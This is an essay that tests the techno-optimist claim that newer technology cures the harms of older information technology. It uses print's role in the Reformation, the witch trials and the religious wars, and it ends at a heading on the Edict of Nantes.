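# Does history support fixing the harms of information technology with newer technology?

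## The claim and how history could test it

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology plays a leading part in making human life go well. Techno-optimists usually admit that inventions also do harm, and many add that later inventions repair it. Information technology provides some of the oldest cases for testing this claim. Printed polemic accompanied the religious wars of sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Europe, dictators used radio for propaganda, and email brought spam. These problems later eased from their worst, and newer technology existed when they did, but that alone does not show that the technology caused the improvement.

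The claim comes in two versions. In the strong version, later technology ended the harms without needing institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules or an organisation that shapes conduct, such as a law, treaty, court, regulator, profession or standards body. In the joint version, technology was necessary but worked only together with institutions. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to do about a new medium, because building the next device is enough only if the strong version is right. Under the joint version, somebody also has to write the law, staff the regulator or agree on the standard.

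### What the optimists have said

The best-known recent statement of the claim comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that more technology can solve any "material problem", whether nature or technology created it. He lists seven problems and an invention that addressed each, such as the Green Revolution for starvation and electric light for darkness. The other five are cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty. People suffered from all seven long before modern technology, so the examples do not illustrate the claim that technology can solve problems it created. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen does discuss one such problem, environmental damage, and points out that American carbon emissions per head are lower than a century ago, but he does not mention print or radio.

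Andreessen's sentence probably does not cover propaganda. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and hatred between Catholics and Protestants was not a material shortage. His view of institutions is also less simple than the slogan. He praises markets, which are institutions by most definitions, and he counts among his enemies "trust and safety", "risk management" and institutions that he thinks were vital when they were young but have since decayed. That last complaint is about institutions as they are now, and it leaves open what they achieved earlier.

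Critics tend to give him a broader claim than he made. Avle and Hardy (2024), in *Scholars explain the ideology that says technology is the answer*, describe techno-optimism as the idea that technological progress can solve every problem. Their counter-example comes from information technology. They write that social media offered superficial relief for loneliness while public spaces eroded and journalism declined. They assert this without measuring it, but it is the right kind of objection because it concerns a new medium that its promoters presented as a cure.

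Andreessen had earlier taken a different line on radio. bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), a blog post, quotes his June 2023 essay, which lists radio with electric lighting and the car among technologies that set off a "moral panic". He grants in the same passage that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. But he mainly argues that people exaggerated the danger, in which case it needed no cure.

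Kevin Kelly, a writer long associated with *Wired* magazine, comes nearer to a general rule. In notes on one of his talks, posted at steve.blog (2010), he says that whenever a new technology causes a problem "the solution is always a better technology". In a later video, *How we build the future*, he makes the same point about AI but calls it an aspiration, not a prediction. He calls the hoped-for direction "protopia", a world that improves by about one per cent a year. That compounds to a factor of roughly 2.7 over a century, but many particular harms might still never go away. Kelly accepts this, and in an interview quoted in the blog post *Technium* he says every new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves. He also admires the Amish because they judge each device, before they let it in, by whether it keeps their communities together, and a shared criterion that a community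 enforces is an institution.

The most direct discussion of print is the economist Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Cowen credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. He counts the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao among its harms, and asks whether the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century should be counted too. He concludes that anyone redoing world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat". His claim is that the benefits of print exceed its harms, which can be true even if the harms never declined. He does not say that a later technology cured them.

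Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published the most careful statement of the claim in November 2023, partly in reply to Andreessen. He wrote that version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but he immediately added that this takes deliberate human effort and does not happen automatically. In his account, the ozone layer is recovering because governments acted through agreements like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying it. He says solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to pay for research. He therefore holds the joint version of the claim, not the strong one, and it is the basis for d/acc, his programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence. His examples are environmental, so they apply to print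 or radio only by analogy.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, was sympathetic and added that much progress has come from social ideas such as voting and civil rights, and some from giving up technologies such as asbestos, the pesticide DDT, and the CFCs covered by the Montreal Protocol. The N and N+1 formula leaves out both kinds of progress. A harm can also end because people stop using version N.

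None of these writers says that later technology ended the harms of print or radio and that institutions were unnecessary. People imply this strong version of the claim more often than they state it, and the closest to a plain statement is one sentence in someone's notes on a talk. The strong version is still worth testing because a common argument depends on it. Anyone who cites the printing press as a reason to leave a new medium unregulated needs to show more than the net benefit Cowen describes. If laws and treaties produced part of that benefit, the example supports regulation at least as well as it supports leaving the medium unregulated.

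### The technological fix since 1966

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, defended the idea earlier and more openly. He coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. A technological fix is an attempt to reduce a social harm by introducing a device or technique, without first changing laws, habits or organisations. Johnston traces the confidence in such fixes to the scientists and technocrats of the years between the world wars.

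Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are harder to solve than engineering problems because they involve far more decisions. A social problem exists because many people, each acting alone, behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. Solving it means persuading all of them, which is slow and often fails. By contrast, Weinberg thought, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. A good fix therefore turns a social problem into an engineering problem. Weinberg's clearest case was the intra-uterine device, which requires one decision, while the contraceptive pill works only if a woman stays motivated every day. He also endorsed Ralph Nader's argument that safer cars would cut road deaths faster than campaigns for better driving.

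Other examples have aged less well. Weinberg proposed, half seriously, that free air conditioning might prevent riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles, and he suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing yet to a fix for war. But Weinberg, who named the technological fix, did not believe the strong version of the claim. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be incomplete and unstable, and "to replace one social problem with another". He agreed with critics that putting a fix into effect also takes social action. In his view, technology "will never replace social engineering", but it can make hard problems less hard and buy time.

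Historians have mostly been harsher. Johnston quotes Thomas Hughes's verdict that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix". In a later book chapter, *The Future for Fixing*, Johnston (2020) lists what such fixes have in common, including a claim to simplicity, a focus on an immediate and local problem, and neglect of possible harms. He adds that human systems have repeatedly had to adapt to support fixes that their promoters had presented as purely technical. This matters for assigning credit afterwards, because adaptation spread over many offices and years is easier to overlook than a device with an inventor and a date.

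Some fixes do work, and Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say which. Their article in *Nature* in December 2008 gave three rules, which Sarewitz's university set out in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
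3. Research helps most when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three rules. A vaccine does nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, its success is hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic technique for two centuries. Teaching reading meets none of them. No method has won lasting dominance, and the blog post *three rules for technological fixes* explains that the best approach depends heavily on the setting.

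Even the vaccine depends on institutions. Sarewitz and Nelson say that its clear benefit lets doctors, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators coordinate, so the technology makes their work easier but does not replace it.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules also suggest that technology should do best against spam and worst where people disagree about what the harm is. Most people can recognise an unwanted advertisement for pills, so it is easy to tell whether a device that removes such advertisements works. In 1525, some readers found a Lutheran pamphlet scandalous and others believed it was true, so no device could have satisfied both groups.

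### What counts as technology

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that good outweighs bad in the world, or will, and that technology is a large part of the reason. He grades versions of this belief by how far the good outweighs the bad, how sure the optimist is, and how much technology contributes.

| Form | How far good prevails over bad | How sure | Role of technology |
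|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | Important |
| Weak | By a margin | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

The last column matters most for the history of particular harms. "Sufficient" means that technology alone would have fixed the harm. The strong version applies this to each harm separately and does not address whether life as a whole is good. Danaher himself concludes that strong techno-optimism is not intellectually defensible, but that a modest form, which relies on human choice and effort, may be. He argues that people have to create devices and can use them for good or ill, so a society also needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn them into working things. Markets, democracies, science and legal regulation each do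 some of the selecting, though imperfectly. In his view, material and social technologies are both necessary, but neither is enough alone.

His phrase "social technologies" raises a problem of definition that can ruin the test. Andreessen defines technology as "new knowledge, new tools". Kelly goes further in the Noahpinion interview *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, describing a "technium" that includes everything humans make and has tendencies of its own. Suppose a historian shows that peer review, in which specialists judge a manuscript before it is published, did more than any machine to make printed science reliable. On the wide definition, peer review is new knowledge about how to check claims, so the improvement still came from technology. The Montreal Protocol could likewise be classed as technology because it was a new technique of international coordination. Every remedy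 people devise is then technology by definition, so no historical finding could count against the claim.

The claim also can't be refuted if it has no deadline. If a harm persists after a hundred years, an optimist can always say that the right invention has not arrived yet. History can test the claim only if we specify what counts as technology and roughly when the cure should have come.

Writers disagree about whether to define technology widely enough to include institutions. Danaher reports that the historian Jon Agar and the critic Evgeny Morozov find this definition absurdly broad, since it would count even an institution that opposes technology as a technology. The economist Brian Arthur, by contrast, sees real similarities between organisations and machines, because people design and improve both as means to ends. But testing whether devices were enough to fix the harms of print,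 radio and spam requires a definition that separates devices from treaties.

Three narrower terms avoid the problem. A successor medium is a later technology for spreading information, as radio was after print. A defensive tool is a technology built to counter a particular harm, such as a spam filter. An institution, as already defined, is a lasting rule or organisation. This report treats successor media and defensive tools separately because the reasons to expect help from them differ. Nobody invented radio to calm religious conflict, so any calming effect it had was a side effect, whereas programmers build spam filters specifically to block spam.

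Real remedies often combine tools with institutions. An email company may run a spam filter that depends on a list of known offenders, which several companies have agreed to maintain. The filter is a tool, and the agreement is an institution. We can roughly tell what each contributes by imagining what would stop working if the companies cancelled the agreement but kept the software, and then if they did the reverse.

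The joint version of the claim also needs to be specific. Every device operates in a society with some laws, so "technology plus institutions" can be made to fit any success. A defender has to name the institution and give reasons to think the harm would have been worse without it.

### Four questions for each case

With the terms fixed, a historical case can bear on the claim if there are answers to four questions:

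- Did the technology cause the harm?
- Did the harm decline?
- What brought it down?
- What did the remedy cost?

The first step is to establish causation, because a technology cannot have cured a harm that its predecessor never caused. Cowen calls it "a moot point" whether one can blame the press for the books of tyrants. A reply on the blog New Savanna, *ChatGPT on printing, arithmetic, the clockwork universe, and the steam engine* (2023), objects that accounts like his do not separate the invention of ideas from their spread. If the press only spread a theology that someone had devised without it, it may deserve less blame for the wars and, by the same reasoning, less credit for modern science. Spreading ideas can still be a cause of harm, because a quarrel among professors grows when it reaches every market town. Historians would therefore have to estimate how much smaller the harm would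 have been if the ideas had travelled by hand copying and word of mouth.

Any measure of a harm's decline has to account for displacement, the movement of the harm to another channel or another victim. If fraudsters switch from email to text messages, the number of fraudulent emails will fall while people lose as much money as before. The length of the decline also matters, because if a harm takes a century and a half to fade, any cure has come too late for several generations.

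The strong and joint versions disagree on the third question, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a town receives 100 fraudulent letters a week. With a new detection machine alone the number falls to 90, with a new law alone to 85, and with both to 20. The large drop required both the machine and the law, so it makes no sense to ask which deserves more of the credit. If the strong version were true of this town, the machine alone would have brought the number down to about 20, and the law would have added almost nothing. Historians seldom have all four numbers. Usually they have only the first and last, 100 and 20, and know that a machine and a law were introduced in between, so an optimist can plausibly credit the machine and a regulator the law. Harms also end for reasons that fit neither version, such as armies running out of money, a regime losing a war, or the public growing bored.

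The test should count the problems a fix creates, because Weinberg admitted that fixes tend to replace one problem with another. A censor can end widespread slander by ending most publishing, and a filter that stops nearly all junk mail can also discard a job offer. Some of the new problems affect people who neither took part in the original harm nor chose the remedy, and these are easy to miss when a historian measures only the original harm.

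### Natural experiments and the survivors' record

Comparing places that had a technology with places that didn't is not enough to show what the technology caused, because people choose technologies. Towns that bought presses early may already have been richer, better schooled and more quarrelsome, and any of those differences could explain what happened in them later. A natural experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups whose exposure depended on chance or geography rather than choice.

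Imagine a radio station on a hill that begins to broadcast insults against a minority. A ridge blocks the signal, so 40 villages hear the station and 40 similar villages behind the ridge do not. Before the broadcasts each group averaged two assaults per village a year. A year later the villages with reception average five and the others three. Looking only at the villages with reception, one would blame the station for three extra assaults apiece. But assaults also rose by one where nobody could hear it, perhaps because of a bad harvest. The better estimate of the station's effect is the difference between the two changes:

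(5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 assaults per village a year.

The estimate depends on two assumptions that readers should also check in real studies. The first is that, without the station, assaults would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That may not hold if the villages behind the ridge are poorer or further from the police, because the harvest may then affect them differently. The second is that the broadcasts don't influence the villages that can't receive them. If listeners repeat what they heard to people from those villages at a shared market, the comparison will understate the effect.

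Geography determines who can hear a broadcast station much more often than it determines who gets a remedy. Legislators pass laws where the trouble is worst, so a province with a law against incitement may have more violence than one without, even if the law works well. The evidence about what caused an information harm is therefore often better than the evidence about what ended it, and claims about cures deserve more doubt.

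Survivorship bias is a further problem, and better comparisons within the surviving record cannot fully remove it. The cases available for study are available partly because they turned out well. Suppose ten towns acquire a dangerous invention and three of them destroy themselves, along with their archives. Historians in the other seven would find only records of recovery and put the recovery rate at 100 per cent, when the true rate was 70. If nine towns had destroyed themselves, historians in the last one would still report 100 per cent.

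In real history, the bias is milder but has the same direction. Europe survived its religious wars, so Europeans could write about how the continent adapted to print. Communities that were killed or driven out left fewer accounts, and a history of "how society adjusted" tends to count the people who were still there to adjust. A historian can partly correct for this by looking within surviving societies for smaller failures, such as a region that emptied or a minority that never returned, and counting them as harms, whatever happened to the country as a whole.

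## Print and the religious conflicts of 1517 to 1648

The argument that the printing press caused Europe's religious wars depends on three claims. The first is that the press spread the Protestant Reformation, the movement that broke with the Catholic Church after Martin Luther circulated his Ninety-five Theses in 1517. The second is that the Reformation left western Europe lastingly divided into rival churches. The third is that this division caused the wars, from the German Peasants' War of 1524 to the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648. Economists have tested the first claim with some care. The evidence for the second comes mostly from comparing countries, and historians still dispute the third.

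### What the press changed

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Until then, the hundredth copy of a book took a scribe about as much work as the first. According to *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by the economists Dittmar and Seabold (2017), a good scribe in the 1480s could charge one florin to copy 20 pages. A press paid three florins to set 20 pages of Plato in type, then printed almost 1,000 copies. The typesetting therefore cost the same as a scribe's fee for three copies, though paper and labour at the press were extra.

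In an article for the LSE business blog, the same two economists report that the raw price of books fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century, which compounds to a fall of about 91 per cent over a hundred years. Competition caused part of the fall, since each additional printing firm in a city lowered book prices there by 25 per cent.

Estimates of the number of books printed differ widely. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) repeats a figure of nearly eight million by 1500, while *What is an Incunabulum?* gives about 20 million for the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million for the next century. Even the lower figure may exceed what scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

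Little of this early output threatened the Church, which was the printers' best customer. It ordered prayer books, sermons and, above all, indulgences, the certificates that promised donors relief from punishment for their sins. These were single sheets, printed on one side and paid for in cash. Most of the earliest printers went bankrupt because they produced too many copies of the same large Latin books. The historian Pettegree writes in *Print and the Reformation* that people have assumed a natural affinity between print and Protestantism far more often than they have demonstrated one.

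Luther offered printers something easier to sell. He published 65 original works in the three years after the Theses, about half of them under eight pages long and many in German. It made sense to print a large Latin book in one big edition and ship it across Europe, but with a pamphlet it was simpler to send a single copy to the next city, where a printer could reset the text and have it on sale in two days. By April 1521, printers had issued 615 editions of Luther's works. Wittenberg, the small university town where he taught, had produced about eight books a year before 1517 and averaged ninety a year from then until his death in 1546.

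Most people could not read, but pamphlets were also effective when read aloud, and pedlars called out the titles of illustrated broadsheets to attract buyers. Preachers did much to spread the new ideas. In many cities, a few educated clergy read about them in print and then preached them, so print reached more people than just those who read it.

### Early presses and Protestant cities

Across Europe, cities that had a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant than cities without one. This simple comparison could hide a real effect of the press. Printers chose large towns, university towns and the seats of bishops because customers lived there, and bishops resisted reform.

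Rubin, an economist, addressed the problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting metal type partly secret, so printing spread outwards as they and their apprentices moved. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get an early press than a similar city further away, regardless of what its citizens thought of the pope.

Made-up numbers show how the calculation works. Suppose that cities near Mainz are 40 percentage points more likely to have an early press than similar cities far away, and 12 points more likely to turn Protestant. If distance affects religion only through the press, the extra presses must account for the whole of the 12-point gap. The effect of having a press is then

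12 ÷ 40 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

Rubin's full model also controls for population, trade, universities, bishops, self-government, and each city's distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where the reformer Huldrych Zwingli preached. In the published article, *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) concludes that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The 2012 working paper gives the model's estimates for three dates, alongside estimates from an ordinary comparison with the same controls.

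| Year | Effect of an early press, ordinary comparison | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The figures in the last column are very large, given that only about a third of German-speaking cities had adopted the Reformation by 1530. Rubin thinks the ordinary comparison understates the effect because places with many literate clergy attracted presses and also resisted reform. That is plausible, but using distance from Mainz can magnify a small error. If, in the made-up example, being near Mainz made a city 4 points more likely to be Protestant for a reason unrelated to printing, such as busier roads, only 8 of the 12 points would come from presses, and the true effect would be 20 points instead of 30.

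Rubin looked for signs of such an error and found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city had a bishop, governed itself or grew quickly. In a footnote, he reports that he found no significant effect in 1600 when he used another statistical method. The evidence that early presses helped the Reformation in its first decades is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

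The result also comes from a limited area. Religion did not vary from city to city in Italy, Spain, England or Scandinavia, so those places drop out of the estimates. Most of the remaining variation is within the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of princes and self-governing cities that covered Germany and some of its neighbours.

### Printers who worked for both sides

Most printers would work for anyone, so having a press did not commit a city to either side. Melchior Lotter of Leipzig printed the indulgence manual that offended Luther, then the first Catholic attack on him, and soon sent his son to Wittenberg to print Luther's books. In Strasbourg, even a committed Catholic printer produced Protestant works.

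In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied how many printers competed in each city. About two in five printing cities had only one firm. A sole printer often depended on official orders from the city council. Councils at first opposed the reformers, so he could lose his best contract by printing Luther's work. Where several firms competed, one usually held the council's work, and the others had more reason to try something new.

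Competition among printers might itself have been a sign of an open-minded city, so the two economists used the deaths of printers. A master printer's death weakened his firm and often broke up price-fixing agreements, which let new firms in. The timing of a death had little to do with local religious opinion, so a city that gained competitors shortly before 1517 because a printer had died can usefully be compared with one that did not. Cities with more competition went on to print more religious works, and the effect was strongest for Protestant ones.

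The 2017 draft also examines whether cities passed Reformation laws, which changed church services and often set up public schools and poor relief. Cities whose output of Protestant works in 1518 to 1521 was one standard deviation higher, a common measure of a sizeable difference, were about 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. This figure is a correlation, and it is not statistically significant in one of the four versions of the calculation. Dittmar and Seabold report that their analysis of the printer deaths gives a result in the same direction.

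Both studies support the claim that print spread the Reformation, but they do not show that print caused harm. Becoming Protestant was not in itself harmful, and some of the new laws set up schools for children.

### From protest to lasting division

Religious division was possible without the printing press. Jan Hus, a Bohemian preacher, attacked indulgences a century before Luther, and a Church council burned him in 1415. His followers then fought off several crusades and won a settlement in 1436, before Gutenberg had printed a book. Their success was unusual, since the Church had crushed other movements, including the Cathars of southern France, but it shows that manuscripts and sermons could sustain both a breakaway church and a war.

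Printing did not always lead to religious division either. Italy stayed Catholic, although Venice was among the largest printing centres in Europe. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ 2017) attributes this to loyalty. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, most rulers and subjects remained attached to the Church, so inquisitors could effectively enforce laws against Protestantism. In Germany, the emperor banned Luther's writings in 1521, but many princes ignored the ban or never published it.

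The press probably mattered most at the beginning, when the authorities might still have silenced Luther. Pettegree argues that the flood of pamphlets made him a public figure, so the authorities could no longer dispose of him quietly. After that, princes and city councils had more influence over whether a place stayed Protestant. Rubin's estimates fit this account, since the effect of an early press falls by almost half between 1530 and 1600. He suggests that politics, the Catholic revival and the arrival of presses in more cities explain the decline.

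The Ottoman advance in central Europe also helped the Protestants, because the emperor made concessions to Protestant princes partly to win their support. Without that pressure, the same pamphlets might have met a more determined response. Print is therefore best seen as one of several conditions for the lasting division of Germany, and perhaps a necessary one, though this cannot be tested.

### Manuals for hunting witches

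The link between books and deaths is more direct in the witch trials, because a magistrate could read a manual and follow its instructions. Between about 1450 and 1750, European courts tried roughly 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Ordinary people had believed in witches for centuries. Before printing arrived, theologians had already begun to describe witches as members of a conspiracy with the devil, but few people outside their circles knew the theory.

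In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", which combined this theory with advice on how to interrogate and convict suspected witches. Kramer recommended torture and told judges to accept hearsay. Printers had produced 28 editions by 1650, whereas most books of the time had only one.

Records from 553 cities in Central Europe link the manual to the trials. When the number of editions published in the previous ten years rose from its average of about one to almost three, the odds that a city would hold its first witch trial rose by about 30 per cent. Being close to a place that printed the manual made no difference. Cities were more likely to hold trials if nearby cities had done so or if they had good trading connections, which suggests that officials copied other cities as well as following the manual. Printers may also have reissued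 the manual because persecution was already creating buyers, but only five of the nine cities that printed it held any trials, so local demand, at least, does not explain the editions.

Leeson and Russ argue instead that Catholic and Protestant authorities prosecuted witches to convince undecided Christians that their own church protected people better from the devil. They compare the trials to advertising. After hearing of trials in Catholic Würzburg and Bamberg in the 1620s, for example, the Protestants of Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches.

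To test the idea, they collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries and used 424 battles from the wars of religion to measure how fiercely the churches competed. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried. The figure drops to about 3 per cent after they allow for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all countries in the same decade. Ten additional battles would correspond to more than twice as many people tried under the first estimate, and roughly 36 per cent more under the second.

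Leeson and Russ also found that trials in a given decade had no clear link to battles in the next two, which is what one would expect if the competition came first. Bad weather, which many historians blame for the trials, had no clear effect. But battles are an imperfect measure of competition between churches, and war also brings hunger, disease and weaker courts, all of which could increase accusations. The number of battles alone explains only about 6 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the number of people tried.

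Leeson and Russ did not include printing in their model, so their results do not rule it out as a cause. The dates suggest that printing and rivalry between churches both contributed. Kramer's book had been in print for about seventy years when trials surged after 1555, which is hard to explain if the book alone was enough to cause the surge. Rivalry could explain the delay, but the churches needed a theory of witchcraft and a procedure for trials, and the printed manuals supplied both. The evidence is stronger for witch trials than for any other harm attributed to early print, though the measured effect of the manuals is modest.

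### What the wars were about

Leeson and Russ count nine "wars of religion" between 1522 and 1654, following an earlier historian's list. Whether religion caused them is a long-standing dispute. If it did not, print may have spread the Reformation without causing much of the killing.

Peter Wilson's history of the Thirty Years War, *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), treats the war mainly as a struggle over the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, and above all over how much power the Habsburg emperor had over princes and local assemblies. Wilson accepts that religion mattered and that some militants on each side believed they were fighting a holy war. But he regards them as a minority and argues that the war was not inevitable.

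Alliances and wars in this period did not always follow religious lines. Lutheran Saxony helped the Catholic emperor defeat the Protestant rebels of Bohemia in 1620. Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the emperor from 1631, and joined the war against Catholic Spain in 1635. Denmark and Sweden, both Lutheran, fought each other in the 1640s.

The theologian William Cavanaugh goes further in *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009). He lists many cases across the period in which members of the same church fought each other or members of different churches fought side by side. He also argues that people in the sixteenth century did not separate religion from politics as later writers do. In his view, rulers who were building stronger states caused much of the violence, and the story that the state rescued Europe from religious fanaticism later helped to justify the state's power.

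Strong evidence, particularly from France, supports the other side. In her 1973 essay *The Rites of Violence*, the historian Natalie Zemon Davis found that Catholic and Protestant crowds who attacked their neighbours often imitated religious ceremonies or acted as if they were cleansing the community of pollution. High grain prices did not explain when they rioted. In Germany, the emperor's 1629 Edict of Restitution ordered Protestants to return Church lands taken since 1552, which drove moderate Protestant princes towards armed resistance.

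If, as Cavanaugh argues, people at the time did not separate religion from politics, the wars cannot have been purely political either. Many of the constitutional disputes that Wilson describes concerned who could worship where and who owned Church property. Without the Reformation, those disputes would have been about something else, or might not have arisen. The alliances show that rulers would work with heretics when it suited them, but they do little to explain why a Paris crowd killed Protestants in 1572.

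The long gap before the Thirty Years War is harder to explain by print alone. The Empire's Catholic and Lutheran princes reached a legal settlement in 1555, and the Empire then avoided a general religious war for more than sixty years. Printers were busy and the churches remained divided throughout that time. Something else must have changed by 1618, and the constitutional conflict is the obvious candidate.

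The studies by Rubin and by Dittmar and Seabold measure religion and law, not violence, so they cannot settle whether print contributed to the wars. A researcher also could not simply apply Rubin's method to deaths in war. The method uses a town's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of having a press, but that distance also affected the town's chance of meeting an army, whether or not it had a press. Spanish troops occupied lands near Mainz in 1620, and the Swedes took the city itself in 1631.

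### How many people died

Modern estimates for the Thirty Years War usually range from 4.5 million to 8 million deaths. Estimates for the French Wars of Religion (1562 to 1598) commonly range from 2 million to 4 million, which brings the total for the two conflicts to between 6.5 million and 12 million. The German Peasants' War may have killed another 100,000, and the wars in the Netherlands and the British Isles add several hundred thousand more.

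These numbers are uncertain because few places kept complete records and war destroyed many of those that existed. Older historians thought the Empire lost a third or more of its population in the Thirty Years War, while Wilson and others estimate 15 to 20 per cent. A fall in population also includes people who fled and children who were never born. Most of those who died were victims of disease and hunger, which armies spread and made worse, and some would have died in the epidemics of the period anyway.

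The totals therefore don't measure the harm that print did. Print's share depends on how much the press contributed to the Reformation, how much the Reformation contributed to lasting division, and how much that division contributed to each war. Only the first has been estimated numerically, and that estimate applies mainly to German cities. Rubin's main result barely applies to the wars in which France lost millions of people. Any single figure for deaths caused by the printing press would be a guess.

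### Eisenstein and Johns on the nature of print

Historians also disagree about whether print had fixed effects. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case that it did in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), arguing that the press spread texts more widely, preserved them better and made copies more alike. Scribes added mistakes each time they copied a book, whereas a printer could correct mistakes in the next edition. Scholars in distant cities could compare the same table or map. Eisenstein called this stability "typographical fixity" and thought it helped make both the Reformation and modern science possible, though she did not claim that print was the only cause of either.

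Eisenstein also argued that print loosened people's ties to their local community while drawing them into distant events and causes that had no advocate in their own parish. This could help explain why a reader in the Netherlands came to care about a quarrel in Saxony, though the argument is difficult to test.

Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were less reliable than Eisenstein supposed. Printers pirated one another's work, and copies of the same edition could differ because workers corrected pages while the press was running. A buyer could not be sure that a book was complete, accurate or by the named author. In Johns's account, print became trustworthy because printers, booksellers, authors and readers developed rules and habits over generations, mostly after the wars.

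Luther's pamphlets support Johns on this point. Reprinting spread them across Germany in days, but Luther lost control of the text because printers in cities such as Augsburg reset it without asking anyone in Wittenberg. The artist Lucas Cranach designed title-page borders that made genuine Wittenberg editions easy to recognise, but printers elsewhere soon copied the borders onto imitations.

But unreliable texts did not stop the Reformation. Rubin replies briefly to Johns that the press was connected to the Reformation by its speed, which scribes could not match. A pamphlet with misprints could still turn a reader against the pope. Science depended more on accuracy, because an astronomer who used a table with wrong numbers would get wrong results. The press could therefore spread religious conflict almost as soon as the conflict began, but some of its main benefits came only after people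 had made printed books reliable.

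## How religious war ended and print became more reliable, 1555 to 1750

Large wars between Catholics and Protestants became rare in western Europe after 1648, whatever share print had in causing them. Three legal settlements were meant to stop such wars, the Peace of Augsburg (1555), the Edict of Nantes (1598) and the Peace of Westphalia (1648). Over roughly the same period, Europeans gained newspapers, public postal services, learned journals and better reference books. If the strong version of the optimists' claim is right, these inventions brought peace and the settlements added little. The unreliability of printed books was a separate harm, which eased later and for different reasons.

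### Augsburg and the ruler's choice

Two wars over religion in the Holy Roman Empire between 1546 and 1552 gave neither side a lasting victory. In 1555 Ferdinand, the emperor's brother, reached an agreement with the Empire's princes and free cities at their assembly, the diet, in Augsburg. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, forbids Catholic and Lutheran members of the diet to make war on each other over religion. Each prince kept the church he had established and could require his subjects to join it. Subjects who refused could sell their property and leave. In 1586 the law professor Joachim Stephan summed up the principle as *cuius regio, eius religio*, which the encyclopedia entry *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* translates as "whose the regime, his the religion".

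The peace worked by making religion a local decision. Before it, a Lutheran duke could keep his church only while the emperor was too weak to suppress it, so he had a reason to weaken the emperor even if he didn't want to convert anyone else. The agreement removed that reason. It also let Protestants keep most of the Church property they had taken by 1552 and required imperial judges to reject lawsuits about it. Much of the hardship fell on ordinary believers. A Catholic family in a Lutheran duchy might have to convert or leave, though heresy laws had previously threatened dissenters with death.

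Where the two sides could not agree, the negotiators often chose wording that each could read in its own way. Schilling, in *War and Peace at the Emergence of Modernity*, treats this deliberate ambiguity as a legal skill and credits the peace with two or three generations of calm. But the ambiguity also left disputes for later. Duhamelle (2010), reviewing Ralf-Peter Fuchs's *Ein „Medium zum Frieden“*, explains that Catholics thought no more Church property could change hands after 1552, while Protestants thought the agreement had also approved their later seizures.

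Another clause required any Catholic bishop who turned Protestant to give up his office and lands. Ferdinand imposed it on his own authority, without the parties' agreement. In 1583 the archbishop of Cologne converted, tried to keep his territory, and lost it in a war that lasted until 1588. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor. Three of the others were already Protestant, so a Protestant Cologne would have given Protestants a majority.

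The Peace of Augsburg also excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran, but several princes still became Calvinists, members of the Reformed branch of Protestantism. The peace had protected the churches that Lutheran rulers already had, but bishoprics, later seizures and Calvinists remained in dispute. By 1618 the imperial courts could no longer settle such quarrels in a way that both sides accepted. In May of that year, as Wilson recounts in *The 30 Years’ War (1618-48) and the Second Defenestration of Prague* (2018), Bohemian nobles began a revolt by throwing three Habsburg officials out of a window in Prague Castle. The Elector Palatine, one of the Calvinist princes, accepted the crown of Bohemia from the Protestant rebels in 1619 and helped turn a local revolt into a German war.

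### The Edict of Nantes and its revocation

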